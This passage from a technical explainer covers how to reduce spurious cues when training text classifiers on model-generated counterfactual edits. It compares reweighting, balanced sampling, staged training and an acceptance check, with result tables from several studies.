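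| Beer, palatability | 23.1 | 24.7 | 37.6 |
| Hotel, location | 71.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| Hotel, service | 66.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.0 |
| Headphones, connectivity | 50.3 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| Restaurants, food | 54.6 | 51.5 | 57.4 |

The final round has the best average in every case, but only smell and location show a large improvement with little variation between runs. For palatability, cleanliness and restaurants, the standard deviation is 17 to 21 points. One of the three restaurant runs settled on an aspect other than food, as the theory predicts for a selector that starts too far off. The process took at most five rounds, each requiring three or four selectors to be trained. The results do not show whether the final classifiers were more accurate on new text.

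This method avoids a generator's stock phrases because it swaps whole sentences between reviews. But it takes those sentences only from the 10% of selected sentences in each class that the classifier was most confident about. Each one is reused in about five or more edited reviews per pass through the data, always with the same label, so the repeated sentences are themselves direction cues. A developer who uses a language model could borrow only the selector, to mark the passage that the model should change.

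### Reweighting and balanced sampling

If a cue remains in the data, the developer can reduce its effect during training. Reweighting gives each text the weight

w = P(y)P(g) / P(y, g),

where y is its label and g the group it belongs to, such as "contains a negation" or "edited". After weighting, the group no longer predicts the label. Balanced sampling has a similar effect, by drawing equally from every combination of label and group.

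Of the 1,000 edits in the invented audit data, 325 contain a negation, and only 25 of those are positive. Each of the 25 gets a weight of 6.5, and each of the 300 negative edits with a negation gets 0.54. The standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 512, so the weighted data carry about as much information as 512 unweighted texts. A few odd edits among the 25 could also mislead the classifier.

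Reweighting cannot add examples to a group that has none. In the sexism data, every edit is labeled "not sexist", so sexist edits have to come from new text, such as sexist posts that the generator has reworded with their label unchanged. Reweighting can also remove useful evidence, and one of UNMASK's retraining methods lowered accuracy on the hardest MultiNLI group.

A related technique, product of experts, trains a small model on the suspected features alone and adds its log-probabilities to the main model's during training. The main model then gains little from learning what the small one already predicts, and the developer discards the small one afterwards. In earlier results that Wu and colleagues cite for comparison, this method lost about 0.3 points on SNLI, scoring 90.1%, and gained nearly two on SNLI-hard, scoring 82.2%, without generating or discarding any text.

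### A recent pipeline with balanced sampling

The NLI pipeline that Román Jaimes published in December 2025 combines model-written edits with a sampling scheme. GPT-5 mini edits the premises of 14,631 SNLI pairs that contain any of the 20 phrases his score ranks highest for each label. The pipeline keeps an edit only if both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash approve it. The classifier, ELECTRA-Small, trains first on ordinary SNLI, then for three more passes on the 29,262 original and edited pairs plus an equal number of SNLI pairs drawn afresh for each pass.

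| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on test pairs with edits | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then originals and edits only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then originals and edits, mixed with SNLI | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The fresh SNLI pairs stopped the classifier from forgetting ordinary examples. But "balanced" refers only to the mix of the contrast set and SNLI, and the scheme does not balance labels between edited and original texts. GPT-5 mini turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so no edited pair is labelled neutral. A classifier that recognises edited premises can therefore rule out "neutral", which raises its chance of guessing the label correctly from one third to one half.

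The only check for cues was a hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 49.3% on the test pairs but cannot detect cues in the edited premises. The paper reports no premise-only classifier. The 468 test edits came from the same generator and judges as the training edits, so they may contain the same cues. Requiring correct labels for both versions does not rule out reliance on a cue, since a classifier can use meaning to label the original and GPT-5 mini's writing patterns to label the edit. Some of the improvement from 63.5% to 81.0% could therefore come from such patterns.

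### Training on synthetic data first

Another option is to train on synthetic and real data in separate stages. In image experiments by Qraitem and colleagues, classifiers did much better when they trained first on balanced synthetic images and then on real ones than when they trained on both together.

For text, the first stage would use two generated versions of each original, one reworded and one flipped, and the second stage would use the human-written originals. Within each stage, every text comes from the same source, so the classifier gains nothing by recognising that source. The first stage needs both versions because the flipped versions alone contain the old shortcuts in reverse.

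The second stage brings the original shortcuts back, so it should be short, with small updates to the model. This order also doesn't remove a direction cue, because "simply" still predicts a negative label throughout the first stage. The originals may weaken that link later if people use the word in both positive and negative reviews. A limited search found no test of this order on counterfactual text. Román Jaimes's pipeline roughly reverses it, starting with human-written data, and a similar reversal did worse in the image experiments.

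### When flawed edits still beat reweighting

A developer who already knows the old shortcut could reweight the original examples instead of generating new text. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) compares reweighting with generated edits that change a spurious attribute and keep the label. In its main example, a model rewrites a patient's hospital notes as another caregiver would have written them.

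Their error bound for reweighting gets worse as the label and the attribute become more closely linked, but this penalty shrinks as the dataset grows. The bound for augmentation does not have this penalty, but it includes the distance between generated and genuine text, which more data does not reduce. Augmentation with flawed edits is therefore most likely to outperform reweighting when the dataset is small and the shortcut is strong.

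One experiment used short restaurant reviews, sampled so that mentioning the food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. On test data without this correlation, a classifier trained on the original reviews scored 64%, and reweighting raised this to 68%. With rewrites guided by genuine reviews with similar ratings, the classifier scored 75%. With generated reviews that lacked this guidance, it scored 62%, lower than with no generated text.

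Feder and colleagues also simulated edits that move the spurious attribute only part of the way to its new value. Even when edits covered on average a fifth of the distance, augmentation beat reweighting under a strong correlation. That result covers incomplete edits, but not the extra changes that generator artifacts introduce. Their bound is also little help with artifacts. It measures distance as total variation, which equals 2q − 1 if the best possible detector tells generated from genuine text with accuracy q, so a harmless phrase that appeared in every edit and in no genuine text would give the maximum distance of 1.

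The linear model from earlier gives a more direct answer for direction cues, though this calculation goes beyond the published work. The table applies the weights given earlier to new texts in which the old spurious feature and the artifact both have mean zero and variance 1, whatever the label.

| Training data | Accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 76.0% |
| Originals and ideal edits | 84.1% |
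| Originals and edits, d = 1 | 81.8% |
| Originals and edits, d = 2 | 78.9% |

In this model, accuracy stays above 76% however large d becomes, so flawed edits are always better than no edits. With unlimited data, reweighting the originals reaches 84.1% and beats any edits with a direction cue. But it divides the effective sample size by about 14, so 1,700 reviews would count as roughly 118. That reduction matters a great deal in real text, which has thousands of features, though it matters little with only two. The model also overstates the benefit of the edits if the artifact predicts the opposite label in practice. For example, if satisfied reviewers often write "simply wonderful", a classifier that has learned to treat "simply" as negative will lose more accuracy than the table shows.

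### An acceptance check

Before using the augmented classifier, the developer should test it on human-edited pairs and on pairs from a generator not used to write or filter the training data. That generator should come from a different model family and use a prompt with different examples, since generators copy words from their prompts. Someone also has to check the labels of the test edits by hand, because wrong labels can raise the score of a classifier that follows the cue.

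The improvement over a classifier trained only on the originals is the useful figure, measured separately on each set. Suppose augmentation raises accuracy by 12 points on new edits from the training generator, but by only 4 on human edits and 5 on the other generator's edits. Most of the 12 points then probably come from patterns specific to the training generator. Small test sets can hide such a gap. With 488 edits in each of two sets and accuracy near 90%, the two scores must differ by about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

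A classifier trained on human edits may have learned habits that the test's editors share, so it is an unfair standard for judging other classifiers on a test of human edits. In CORE's results, training on human edits raised accuracy on that test by 4.8 points and training on CORE's edits raised it by 2.6, but CORE's edits helped more on SST-2. The developer should therefore also measure accuracy on unedited text from users.

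Neither set of edits will reveal a habit that people and both generators share, such as negation, so the developer still needs to run the insertion and removal tests on human-written text. If the classifier improves much more on the training generator's edits than on the others, the developer can use the counts by flip direction to decide which habits to look at first, then regenerate the edits that show them and repeat the check.
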